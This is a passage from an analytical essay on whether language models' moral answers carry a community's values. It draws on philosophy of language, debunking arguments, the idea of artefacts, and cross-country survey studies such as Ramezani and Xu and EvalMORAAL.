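So far the model has been a tool for learning about the villagers. But it also writes as they do, and when it calls something "wrong", it seems to use their word with their meaning. A theory from the philosophy of language gives some support to this impression.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) opens by comparing two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants happen to trace it in the sand as they crawl, and their trail isn't about anybody. In the second, Luke, a student who has read one inaccurate line about the mathematician Peano, sends it in a text message. His message is about Peano, and it is false because the proof was Gödel's. The only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so Luke's beliefs can't be what links the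 name to Peano. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it through a historical chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

This view is called semantic externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", they are wrong, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

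Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to answer a common argument that models' words can't refer to anything because models receive only strings of symbols and have never touched an apple. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. The strings that models receive have histories, and those histories may be enough to connect a model's words to the world, provided that the model belongs to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does, though they count a model's ordinary-looking conversation as evidence that it does. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect that most people would accept Izzy as a member of their speech community.

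Some critics accept externalism but not this use of it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that speakers' intentions help determine what their words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and do not claim to know whether models have one. They also accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of some of its words indeterminate.

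If they are right and their argument also covers moral words, which they do not discuss, then the village model's "wrong" means what the villagers mean by it. But we learn almost nothing from this about whether the model's answers follow the village's norms, because people who reject a community's moral judgements must also use its moral words in the community's sense. A villager who leaves his dying mother with a hired stranger and insists that this isn't wrong contradicts his neighbours only if he means by "wrong" what they mean.

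Externalism even widens the gap. It is persuasive because Luke can refer to Peano while being wrong about him, and by the same reasoning a model could use "wrong" in the village's sense while misjudging most of what the villagers condemn. There may be a limit to this, because Putnam thought that speakers need some grasp of the typical features of what they are talking about. Someone who called only rain and furniture wrong would hardly be using the villagers' word. But a small overlap with the villagers' judgments is enough, so a model could meet this requirement and still be wrong about nurses.

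Moral words also differ from "beech" in who can correct their use. Someone who mistakes an elm for a beech will normally accept a botanist's correction. But if village elders declare hired nursing wrong, a villager can reply that they are mistaken, and nobody would conclude that the villager doesn't know the language.

### What kind of thing gives the answer?

Whether a model could hold values at all depends on what a model is, and there are several competing accounts of that. Farrell and colleagues regard large models as a cultural and social technology, in the same family as print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and gross domestic product does something similar for a whole economy. Nobody can recover the original details from such lossy summaries. On this account, the answer about the nurse is a kind of statistic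 computed from the letters. It can carry information about the villagers, but asking whether the model shares their values makes no more sense than asking whether the price of wheat shares the farmers' values.

Farrell and colleagues think that people create new beliefs and values, which technologies then transmit and reorganise. The model's "yes" would therefore be a rearrangement of what the villagers wrote about parents, hay and other matters. They add that models reproduce common patterns more accurately than rare ones. If the developer had mixed the village's letters into text from the whole internet, the answer would probably reflect other people's views about nursing, even if the visitor named the village. A model can describe a small group poorly in this way and still be extremely good at solving new problems.

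Lederman and Mahowald start from a similar picture, which they call bibliotechnism, in which a model is like a library or a photocopier and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, but only because an author's original page did. They call this derivative meaning, and they show that even a sentence nobody has written before can have it. A simple program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from meaningful text.

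The example counts against the cultural reading. A model could likewise combine the villagers' words into a moral verdict that is meaningful in their language but that every one of them would reject. So the fact that a verdict gets its meaning from the villagers doesn't show that they agree with it.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the library picture. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person truthfully under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction, which fits Robespierre. Presumably no text in the training data calls Robespierre by that name, so the model can't have copied the connection. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing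 so explains its behaviour well, so for them this is evidence that the model has such states. Lederman and Mahowald conclude more cautiously that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have them.

If models do have beliefs, they are more like librarians than libraries, and the answer about the nurse might be the model's own opinion, but that would not make it the village's opinion. A librarian who has read every letter in the archive knows what the villagers think and may disagree with all of it. "Yes, it would be wrong" could be a report of the villagers' view, sincere agreement with it, or a private conviction, and the answer on a questionnaire would be the same in each case.

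Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. They compare it to an improvising performer because it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user tells the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and then tells it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues say that the chatbot doesn't settle on one character at the start either, and that a model without post-training has no authentic voice of its own underneath the roles.

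In the village, the model might answer the visitor's question as the priest, or as a son who resented the years he spent at his father's bedside, and generating the answer again might produce the other character. Each answer would portray a villager as strict or lenient, and the portrayal could be accurate or a caricature. If the model answered "wrong" in 80 runs out of 100, it would not follow that 80 per cent of the villagers would give that answer, since a few prolific letter-writers may have supplied most of the characters. Companies use prompts and further training to make commercial assistants favour a friendly, helpful and polite persona. On the role-play account, the default profile of such a model describes a character that the company chose.

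*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) gives a related account that replaces characters with perspectives. It proposes that a model contains many perspectives and that every prompt brings out one of them, whether or not the user intends it. A perspective is broader than a character, since a computer's log file or a program written by thousands of people has one too. The word "superposition" comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle is in several states until someone measures it.

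Kovač and colleagues gave an early version of ChatGPT questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values and Hofstede's six dimensions, varying the context in ways that should not have affected the answers. When a short conversation about chess, grammar or jokes came first, the scores on all sixteen scales differed significantly between topics. Scores also differed when the researchers formatted the questions as computer code. In C++, for example, the model scored lower on benevolence than in an ordinary chat. The researchers conclude that the values a model expresses in one context are weak evidence of those it would express in another. On their account, the claim that a model has the values of country A is incomplete unless the researcher specifies the contexts.

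These results are strong evidence that answers depend on context, but weaker evidence that each context brings out a perspective. There is no particular reason to think that C++ programmers care less about kindness, and the format may just have disturbed the answers. Kovač and colleagues ask whether all the cultural perspectives that models express come from the training data or whether models "hallucinate" some of them. The answer about the nurse could be one such hallucination. Their picture remains influential, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a difficulty in evaluating a model's moral competence. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) make a compatible point in *Computational Hermeneutics*. They call generative models "both one and many" because the models reflect particular choices about data and also contain voices that contradict one another.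 *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses the term "machine culture" to mean regularities in a model's behaviour, not values it has internalised.

Pock and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think morality itself is a social construct. A child learns what "fair" means from how people connect it with effort, reward and blame, and the child's own use of the word then influences what it means to others. They see a parallel in language models, which form concepts from the connections between words during training and put those connections back into the world when they produce text. They say a model therefore grasps morality "in concept", but add on a poster for the paper that models may still fail to grasp its content. For instance, a model asked about gay marriage can answer as a religious fundamentalist, a libertarian or a hedonist would, because it has learned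 how the whole debate goes.

For the village, this suggests that the model might have learned what the villagers count as a reason. It could produce an argument that hiring a nurse is wrong, based on the duty to parents, and an argument that it isn't, based on the hay harvest. The villagers might recognise both as the kind of argument they make themselves. That would be an achievement, and quite possibly a better representation of the village than a yes or no. But Pock and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the model faithfully represents society, and a researcher would need to establish that.

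They also suggest that when a model approves of helping a friend spread fake news, researchers might treat the answer as a sign of a socially real system of moral meaning before treating it as a mistake. But unless researchers have an independent way to find people who hold such a view, any output would count as evidence of somebody's morality.

The village might also come to hold the view after the model has expressed it. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) examines how people take up machine-written phrases until these become part of a community's shared language. It denies that statistical regularities in a model's output have any authority as norms, but argues that they can become norms of usage through what people and institutions do with them. Something similar could happen with a moral verdict. If the villagers read the model's answer, repeated it to one another and began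 to reproach anyone who hired a nurse, they would have a norm against hiring one. A researcher who visited ten years later would find that the model agreed with the village, and might easily conclude that the model had learned the norm from the letters.

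## What is an artefact, and can an artefact still carry a culture's values?

A feature of a result is an artefact, relative to a particular claim, if it would have appeared even if the claim were false. The village model already classed hiring a nurse as wrong before the villagers had any norm on the subject, so an artefact misled the researcher who came ten years later and concluded that the model had learned the norm from the letters.

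Under this definition, whether a feature is an artefact depends on the claim being made. The program that always picks the middle of the scale gave answers closer to country A's than to country B's. This closeness is an artefact if the claim is that A's people influenced the program's answers, but not if the claim is only that its answers are numerically nearer to theirs.

According to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen, both at Washington University in St. Louis, similarly define an artefact as the product of a disruption in the causal route from the thing under study to the data. What counts as a disruption depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist has to ignore the sparkles because they aren't in the kidney itself,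 but a medical researcher can use them to find the stones. Similarly, the caution that post-training adds to a model's answers gets in the way of studying the training corpus, but it is a result for someone studying the company that trained the model.

Giving a moral questionnaire to a machine is artificial, but that alone doesn't make the scores artefacts. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, discusses an experiment in which people rated cartoons while holding a pen between their teeth, which works the muscles used for smiling. This set-up was unusual but a reasonable way to test whether smiling makes people feel happier. For Feest, an artefact arises when an assumption connecting the data to the conclusion is false. A researcher who infers a country's values from a model's scores makes several such assumptions,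 for instance that people from that country wrote the relevant text.

The word "artefact" also has an older sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions its use for simple handmade objects that represent a culture. An archaeologist can learn about potters from the shape of a pot, but not from a crack that a plough made in it centuries later. Similarly, a model's value profile may contain some features that reflect a culture and others that don't.

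### Measurement, data and modelling artefacts

If a pollster asks "Don't you agree that parents deserve respect?", some people who would have hesitated over a neutral question will say yes. Their agreement is a measurement artefact. In a value profile, a measurement artefact is a feature that comes from how the values were elicited (the wording, answer options, order, language, role and scoring) and disappears when they are elicited in a different but equally good way. For example, a model that tends to choose the first option will look traditional on a questionnaire that lists the traditional answers first.

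A data artefact arises from which texts entered the corpus rather than from what the community values. If a country's believers mostly discuss morality in person and its atheists mostly discuss it online, a model trained on web pages may express more secular values than the country's people hold. A census can mislead in the same way, even if every form is accurate. Census takers who call only during working hours will miss many households where everyone has a job, and will report too high a share of pensioners.

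Processing can also distort complete and accurate data. If two towns average 1.6 and 2.4 children per household and a statistician rounds both figures to 2, the towns look identical. A modelling artefact is a feature that comes from the training method or the developer's choices rather than the corpus. For example, raters who reward balanced answers might push a model towards the middle of the abortion scale whatever its corpus contains.

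A single feature can have several of these causes. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank five moral foundations by their importance in the model's own ethical logic. All seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. The paper proposes four explanations. Two concern the corpus, which Neuman and colleagues think contains too much urban, educated, Western writing and an academic ethics built on universal principles. The other two concern post-training, in which raters reward inclusive language and developers steer models away from controversy. The question may also have contributed, since a model's description of its priorities may not match its judgements about particular cases.

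### The debunking argument

Someone who suspects that a model's answer is an artefact can argue as follows:

1. A model's answer is evidence of what a community values only if the community's values are part of the best explanation of the answer.
2. The best explanation of this answer mentions only other things, such as the order of the options or a rule that the developer wrote.
3. Therefore this answer is not evidence of what the community values.

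The first premise needs a small repair. For a model's answers to be evidence about a community's values, the best explanation of the answers has to include either those values or something that also shaped them. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm even though the storm doesn't explain the reading, because low pressure explains both. Similarly, suppose that a model learned morality from a collection of old sermons, and that a village whose letters it never saw grew up on the same sermons. The villagers' values don't explain the model's answers, but the answers are still some evidence about those values.

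Evidence also comes in degrees. Suppose a model would approve of divorce with probability 0.9 if the community behind its corpus approved, and with probability 0.6 if the community did not, because its post-training favours tolerant answers. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(model approves | community approves) ÷ P(model approves | community does not) = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

A model might approve of a practice with probability 0.9 if the community approves of it and 0.6 if the community does not. A researcher who was 50 per cent confident that the community approves should then become 60 per cent confident on seeing the model approve. If post-training raised the lower probability to 0.9, the model would be equally likely to approve in either case, and the researcher would learn nothing about the community from its answer.

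Philosophers have used arguments of this form on many subjects, including religion, mathematics, colour and time (Korman, *Debunking arguments*). In metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, the target is usually realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that evolution has had a huge influence on what people value, and that realists must explain how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in. Realists could reply that natural selection favoured creatures who grasped those truths, but Street finds this scientifically implausible. If they reply that there is no relation, she argues, then most of our value judgements are probably wrong, and she compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the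 boat.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) sets out the general form of a debunking argument. A person holds a belief because of some process, that process is "off track" (it does not track the truth), and so the belief is unjustified. An example is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. But the full explanation of any belief includes some irrelevant factors. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and this is no reason to doubt relativity. The argument therefore works only if the off-track process leaves no room for one that does track the truth. Showing that post-training influenced a model's answer is not enough to debunk it, because the corpus may have influenced it too.

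*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* objects that these arguments switch between two readings of their central claim, one plausible but harmless and the other damaging but false. The claim "training explains the model's answer" is similarly ambiguous. It is trivially true if it means only that training caused the answer. It is damaging only if it means that training did so through a process unrelated to what people value, and a critic needs evidence for that.

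Kahane also points out that debunking a belief does not show that it is false. An unreliable process can still produce a true belief, and a model's answer can agree with a community's values by accident. Debunkers also need to check whether their argument undermines their own position. A reader who dismisses GPT-4's closeness to Iran as an accident needs a reason not to dismiss another model's closeness to the United States.

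The argument about models avoids an assumption that the argument about evolution needs. Kahane notes that evolutionary debunking assumes that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, since otherwise there would be no truths for our evolved beliefs to miss. The argument about models concerns only whether answers track a community's values, and most Saudi men approve of women working whether or not there are any moral truths. It is also easier to test, because a developer can train two models on letters from two villages, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with different moral truths.

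### People's values have causes too

A woman in Ohio may think divorce is wrong because her parents did, and nobody calls her survey answer an artefact. It may seem unfair, then, to call a model's answer an artefact because training produced it. Kahane would agree up to a point, because every belief has causes, so having causes can't be a defect in itself. The same is true of a model's answers.

The comparison fails because the two answers differ as evidence. The woman is a member of the community, so a survey is right to count her attitude as part of what its members think, however she acquired it, even if it came from a television drama. A model's answer does not add to the number of Ohioans who disapprove of divorce, and it can be evidence about them only if something connects it to them. Its causal history therefore matters in a way that hers does not.

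The woman can also revise her view, and other people can hold her to it. If her daughter's marriage turns violent, she may decide that she was wrong. If she then condemns a neighbour for leaving a violent husband, her daughter can call her a hypocrite. A model may withdraw a verdict when a user objects, but the change lasts only for that conversation.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for a related difference. It proposes that models acquire the language of mature moral reasoning from post-training, without the development that leads people to it. Some of the models justified choices typical of a low stage of moral development with reasoning typical of a high one. People do this too, but those who know them can reproach them for it.

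A model can still carry information about a community's norms. A recording of the woman's voice cannot revise anything or respond to criticism, but it is excellent evidence of what she thought on the day she made it.

### Can a value be both a norm and an artefact?

A model's values can be both norms and artefacts, though people who ask which they are usually assume otherwise. Whether a value is an artefact depends on the claim being made about it. If that claim is about the wrong community, the value may be an artefact relative to the claim and still be a norm in another community.

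Suppose that 30 per cent of a country's adults write online, and that 80 per cent of them approve of divorce, compared with 40 per cent of other adults. Approval in the whole country is then 52 per cent. A model trained on the online text gives an approving answer in 80 runs out of 100, which matches the rate among the writers but is 28 points above the national rate. If the writers also expect one another to treat divorce as acceptable, and reproach those who don't, the model has reproduced a real norm among them, even though its score is a data artefact when used as an estimate for the whole country.

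In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) warns that a corpus is not a democratic sample of human experience, and that marginalised groups may appear in it mainly through outsiders' descriptions. A model could then reproduce outsiders' beliefs about a group as if they were the group's own values. Neuman also suggests that a minority view with a coherent intellectual tradition may influence a model more than a common view that few people have put into words.

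A modelling artefact can also come from someone's norms. In constitutional training, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles the developer has written. Suppose one principle requires the model to present both sides of the abortion debate, and the model's score on abortion moves to the middle of the scale as a result. The score is a modelling artefact if it is used as evidence of the public's values. But the principle may be a norm inside the company, if employees know it, expect one another to apply it when they train and test the model, and object when a colleague ignores it.

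However, it would be a norm about how an assistant should talk, not about abortion. The employee who wrote it might campaign for one side in their own time. Researchers also can't infer the company's norms directly from the model's behaviour, because *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

An average of people's values depends on those values but may not match anyone's. In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas draws on expressivism, the theory that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact, and argues that a model has no attitudes of its own and expresses a compressed average of those in its corpus. Suppose the corpus comes equally from two communities, one whose members answer 2 on the abortion scale and one whose members answer 9. The average is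 5.5, and it would rise to 6.5 if the stricter community moved from 2 to 4. A model that gave the average would therefore carry information about both communities, but its answer would be an artefact relative to the claim that some community takes a moderate view.

It is doubtful that models simply average people's answers. Dogkas also says that they favour majority views and treat minority views as noise, which is different from averaging. If 60 per cent of people answer 2 and 40 per cent answer 9, the average is 4.8 but the majority view is 2, so a model that followed the majority would at least agree with an actual group. Another model might answer 2 in 60 of 100 runs and 9 in the other 40. That model preserves both groups' answers, and the moderate score appears only when the researcher averages the runs.

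### Bias, position and the view from everywhere

Researchers often describe a model's closeness to one country as a bias. Murray-Rust and colleagues, writing in November 2026, object that a bias is a deviation from a standard, and that people who use the word often don't state the standard. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82 per cent of which had no working definition of the term. Anti-discrimination law can supply the standard when a program selects job applicants, but nothing supplies one when a user asks what adult children owe their parents. A model that is "biased towards American values" might be too American compared with the world's population, with the user's own country, or with a point equally far from every country. Each standard would need a moral or political defence.

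Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer the term positionality, which feminist theories of knowledge use for the social position from which someone sees and speaks. They argue that a model's position has layers, which come from the corpus, the fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the application and the conversation itself. At each layer they distinguish who made it, what they intended and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4, a widely used corpus, meant to filter out harmful text, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and text connected with LGBTQ people.

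They contrast this with two other accounts of a model's perspective. Companies tend to present their models as neutral, as if they offered a view from nowhere. Murray-Rust and colleagues attribute to Neuman the idea that models could offer a view from everywhere.

Neuman's proposal starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, race, religion or talents. Real people can't forget who they are, but a model has no such identity to forget, and it has learned from text about a vast range of identities. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approach impartiality by combining viewpoints, whereas Rawls removed them.

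But Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and describes four ways a model could come to sound impartial. It might reason as Rawls's choosers would, average its corpus, repeat the outlook of educated English-language institutions, or use the language of fairness because post-training rewarded it. Neuman also says that bias can only be judged against a baseline, and that calling such a model unbiased would treat one historically situated morality as the neutral standard for all others. This fits Murray-Rust and colleagues' argument, so the two papers disagree less than the contrast between "everywhere" and "somewhere" suggests.

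Where they do disagree, about the source of a model's values, Murray-Rust and colleagues have the better argument. Even if the world's texts contained all of human culture, each model would learn it through one corpus, one group of raters and one company's rules. They call the result "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". This doesn't rule out impartial reasoning, since a judge from a particular town can still decide a case fairly.

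Neuman's proposed experiments could test for that. A researcher would describe invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated populations, incomes and health, and ask the model to choose a policy. The researcher would then replace the invented names with familiar ones, such as Christian and Muslim, without changing the circumstances. If the decision changed, the model would be responding to the names. The ranking of care and fairness above the other foundations can't answer the question, because all four of Neuman's explanations could account for it. Conservatives value care and fairness too, so a simple average of everyone's views might also rank them highest.

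Positionality has its own weakness as a tool for interpreting value profiles. Any profile counts as some position, so finding one is not evidence for or against the claim that a model has learned a community's norms. Murray-Rust and colleagues also accept that a model has no lived experience and cannot be held accountable for what it says, as a person with a position can. But thinking in layers makes the causal question more precise. In a profile close to that of the United States, the individualism might come from the corpus and the caution about abortion from a company rule, and a single distance score would combine the two.

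## Do models' answers match what people in different countries say?

In 2022 Arora and colleagues compared three models with surveys from 13 countries and found no significant match. Ramezani and Xu extended the comparison to 55 countries in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) and got a more mixed result. They asked whether a model's default profile resembles what some group of people think and, separately, whether the model gives the right answers when the prompt names a country.

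In the default test, they named no country. They measured how much more probable GPT-3 made the ending "always justifiable" than "never justifiable" after a phrase such as "getting a divorce is", repeated this with four other pairs of opposite judgements, and averaged the results. They then compared these scores with ratings from 234 English speakers, about half of them from North America or Europe. The correlation was high, at 0.85, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation. However, many of the phrases concern matters on which people agree almost everywhere, such as that one should not kill. Raters from other parts of the world would probably have produced a similar result, so it is weak evidence that GPT-3 matches English speakers in particular.

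For the steered test, they put the name of a country in front of each phrase. They then compared GPT-3's score for each country and topic with the average answer people there gave in the World Values Survey, using 19 questions on topics such as divorce, bribery and suicide from 55 countries. The correlation was 0.41, or 0.35 when GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead. For eight questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put to people in 40 countries, the correlation was 0.50, or 0.66 with multiple-choice questions. GPT-3 matched people's answers more closely for rich Western countries than for the rest.

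Ramezani and Xu then trained GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, on the survey answers, rewritten as sentences about what a person in a given country believes. For combinations of country and topic left out of the training, the correlation with the survey answers rose from 0.27 to 0.83. But when no country was mentioned, GPT-2's match with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71, so training it to describe many countries also changed its default judgements.

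### What a match or a mismatch can show

If a model is steered to answer as a particular group and its answers match that group's average answers, this is evidence that the model contains information about them, whatever its default answers are. A match without steering is evidence only that the model's default answers resemble the group's.

Mismatches are harder to interpret. A model whose default answers differ from those of Iranians may still have learned a great deal about Iranian opinion and report it correctly when asked. If its steered answers are wrong too, the prompt may have failed to bring out what the model learned, or the corpus may contain too little about Iran, or plenty about Iran but mostly by foreigners. Ramezani and Xu could not tell whether GPT-3's errors came from missing text or from text in which English-speaking outsiders described other people's morals.

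Both kinds of mismatch are measured only against survey answers, which can differ from what people think others believe, as they did among the Saudi husbands.

### Better models, and a disagreement about how much better

In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) tried, mostly without success, to repeat the steered result with models of under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For GPT-2 Large, Ramezani and Xu had reported correlations of 0.21 with the World Values Survey and 0.47 with the Pew survey. With the same sentence pattern, Papadopoulou and colleagues got −0.03 and −0.23. A negative correlation means that the model tends to rate higher what people in the survey approve of less. BLOOMZ, a model trained on dozens of languages, did best, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.29 with the World Values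 Survey for two versions of the sentence.

Survey answers of "don't know" were scored as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so a person who had no opinion on divorce counted as stricter than one who called it never justifiable. This may have added some noise to the data.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) added larger models in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. On the World Values Survey, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached 0.54 and GPT-4o reached 0.50. Size alone did not produce a match. Google's Gemma reached 0.44 with only 9 billion parameters, but Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion, scored −0.33, and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 72 billion, scored −0.08.

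Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) report the most favourable result in *EvalMORAAL*. They had 20 models recall the main norms about a topic in a named country, reason step by step about whether people there would find the behaviour acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. They did this five times for each country and topic and averaged the scores. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey, GPT-4o had 0.89, and the weakest model, OpenAI's o1-mini, had 0.67. The average correlation across all the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

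The rise in scores over two years is weak evidence that models learned much more about foreign morals, because the same models scored very differently in the two studies, on the same round of the same survey. GPT-4o scored 0.50 in the earlier study and 0.89 in *EvalMORAAL*, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.04 and 0.75. The models in *EvalMORAAL* reasoned before they answered, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference. When Mohammadi and colleagues skipped the reasoning and used only the probabilities of words, as in the earlier study, Llama 3.3 still scored 0.66. Nobody has explained the remaining gap. Until someone does, 0.90 is best read as what a good model can reach in a favourable set-up.

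### A model can ignore the country and still score well

Each data point in these correlations is one country-topic pair, so a high correlation is easier to achieve than it looks. In the following invented example, a model gives each topic the same score in both countries.

| Topic | People in A | People in B | Model on A | Model on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
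| Divorce | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drinking alcohol | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two countries disagree sharply about divorce and alcohol, but the model's answers don't reflect this at all. Their correlation with the survey is still 0.88, because the model rates stealing far below the other two topics, as people in both countries do. The real surveys also mix topics that people condemn nearly everywhere, such as stealing and wife-beating, with topics that divide them, such as sex before marriage. Some of the 0.90 must therefore come from ranking the topics correctly. To find out how much, a researcher would have to check, topic by topic, whether the model ranks the countries correctly.

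The results for the retrained GPT-2 fit this explanation. When Ramezani and Xu tested it on countries left out of its retraining data, the data still covered every topic in other countries, and the correlation was 0.76. When they left out topics instead, the data covered every country but didn't show how people generally regard the omitted topics, and the correlation was only 0.51.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high overall or too close together. If a model halved every difference in the survey and then raised every approval score by the same amount, its correlation with the survey would still be 1. Ramezani and Xu therefore checked separately whether models give more varied scores to the topics on which countries disagree more. Some of the smaller models did this fairly well on the World Values Survey, but GPT-3 did not, even though its correlations were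 better. Its scores implied that countries disagree more about stealing than about abortion.

The survey results are public, so a model may also have been trained on them. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the Pew survey's website, but its scores and rankings for countries differed from the published ones. The page was evidently in its training data, but it had not memorised the figures. Later models might have. That would not matter to someone who only wants to know what Nigerians told the pollsters. But a match would no longer support the view that the values models express are cultural norms, because the model would have learned about Nigerians from a table of percentages, and the match would not show whether it can pick up a community's standards from what its members write.

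### Simulated countries crowd together

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten American and Chinese models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries, and repeated this in 20 languages. On nearly all of the six dimensions, the models' scores for the countries clustered near the middle of the scale, while the real countries' scores were much farther apart.

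This crowding can make a model look accurate by luck. The simulated Indians came closest to the real scores of their country, but India's real scores are close to the average of all 20 countries, so a model that drifts towards the middle will land near India whatever it has learned about Indians. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this by dividing a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from that country:

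deviation ratio = (distance from the country's real scores to the global average) ÷ (distance from the model's scores to the country's real scores).

The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.02 for India and 0.59 for Bangladesh. A ratio below 1 means that guessing the global average would have come closer to the country's answers than the models did. The ratio was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries.

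The constant in Hofstede's formulas makes this ranking unreliable. The crowding of the simulated countries is more reliable evidence because it concerns only the differences between them.

The same pattern is more extreme in small models. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared how much moral scores vary between countries in the World Values Survey and in five models, again all under a billion parameters. The average variance was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. Sex before marriage divided the surveyed countries most, with a variance of 0.219, but BLOOM's scores favoured it almost equally for every country, with a variance of 0.001. The exact size of the gap means little, since a score computed from word probabilities has no natural equivalent of the survey's "never justifiable". The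 models' scores also leaned towards approval on average, whereas people's answers leaned clearly towards disapproval.

In a third study, how closely the answers crowded together depended heavily on the model. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire to a small and a large model from each of three companies, with personas from 19 cultural contexts and 50 runs for each. For each of the 36 statements, he tested whether a model's answers differed between personas by more than chance. Mistral 7B's answers differed on only 2 statements, and Llama 3.1 8B's on 21. Llama 3.3 70B repeated its answers so exactly on several statements that he could not calculate the test.

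Münker concludes that models flatten moral diversity, but the results for Qwen 2.5 7B don't fit that conclusion well. Its personas for 19 cultures differed significantly on 34 of the 36 statements, and it came closest to the human answers overall. Significant differences between personas may still run in the wrong direction, and the study's distances should be read with caution, because one is 4.335 and two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot be more than 4 points apart. Still, that a small model distinguished the cultures on almost every statement is good evidence that models don't have to flatten moral diversity, even if many tend to.

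### Errors that favour the West

"Moral stereotyping in large language models", by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, suggests that models make worse mistakes than pulling every country towards the middle. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports that the team used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. They asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, ten times for each question, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models. The prompt asked for a factual estimate, not role-play, so a wrong answer cannot be the model's own opinion affecting how it plays a role.

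The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia endorse moral concerns. They underestimated how strongly people in Nigeria, Morocco, Indonesia and other non-Western countries do, and the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To test whether using English caused the errors, the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and prompted the models in those languages, but the underestimates remained. The team also found the same pattern with data from 63 countries and a different theory of morality that has seven dimensions.

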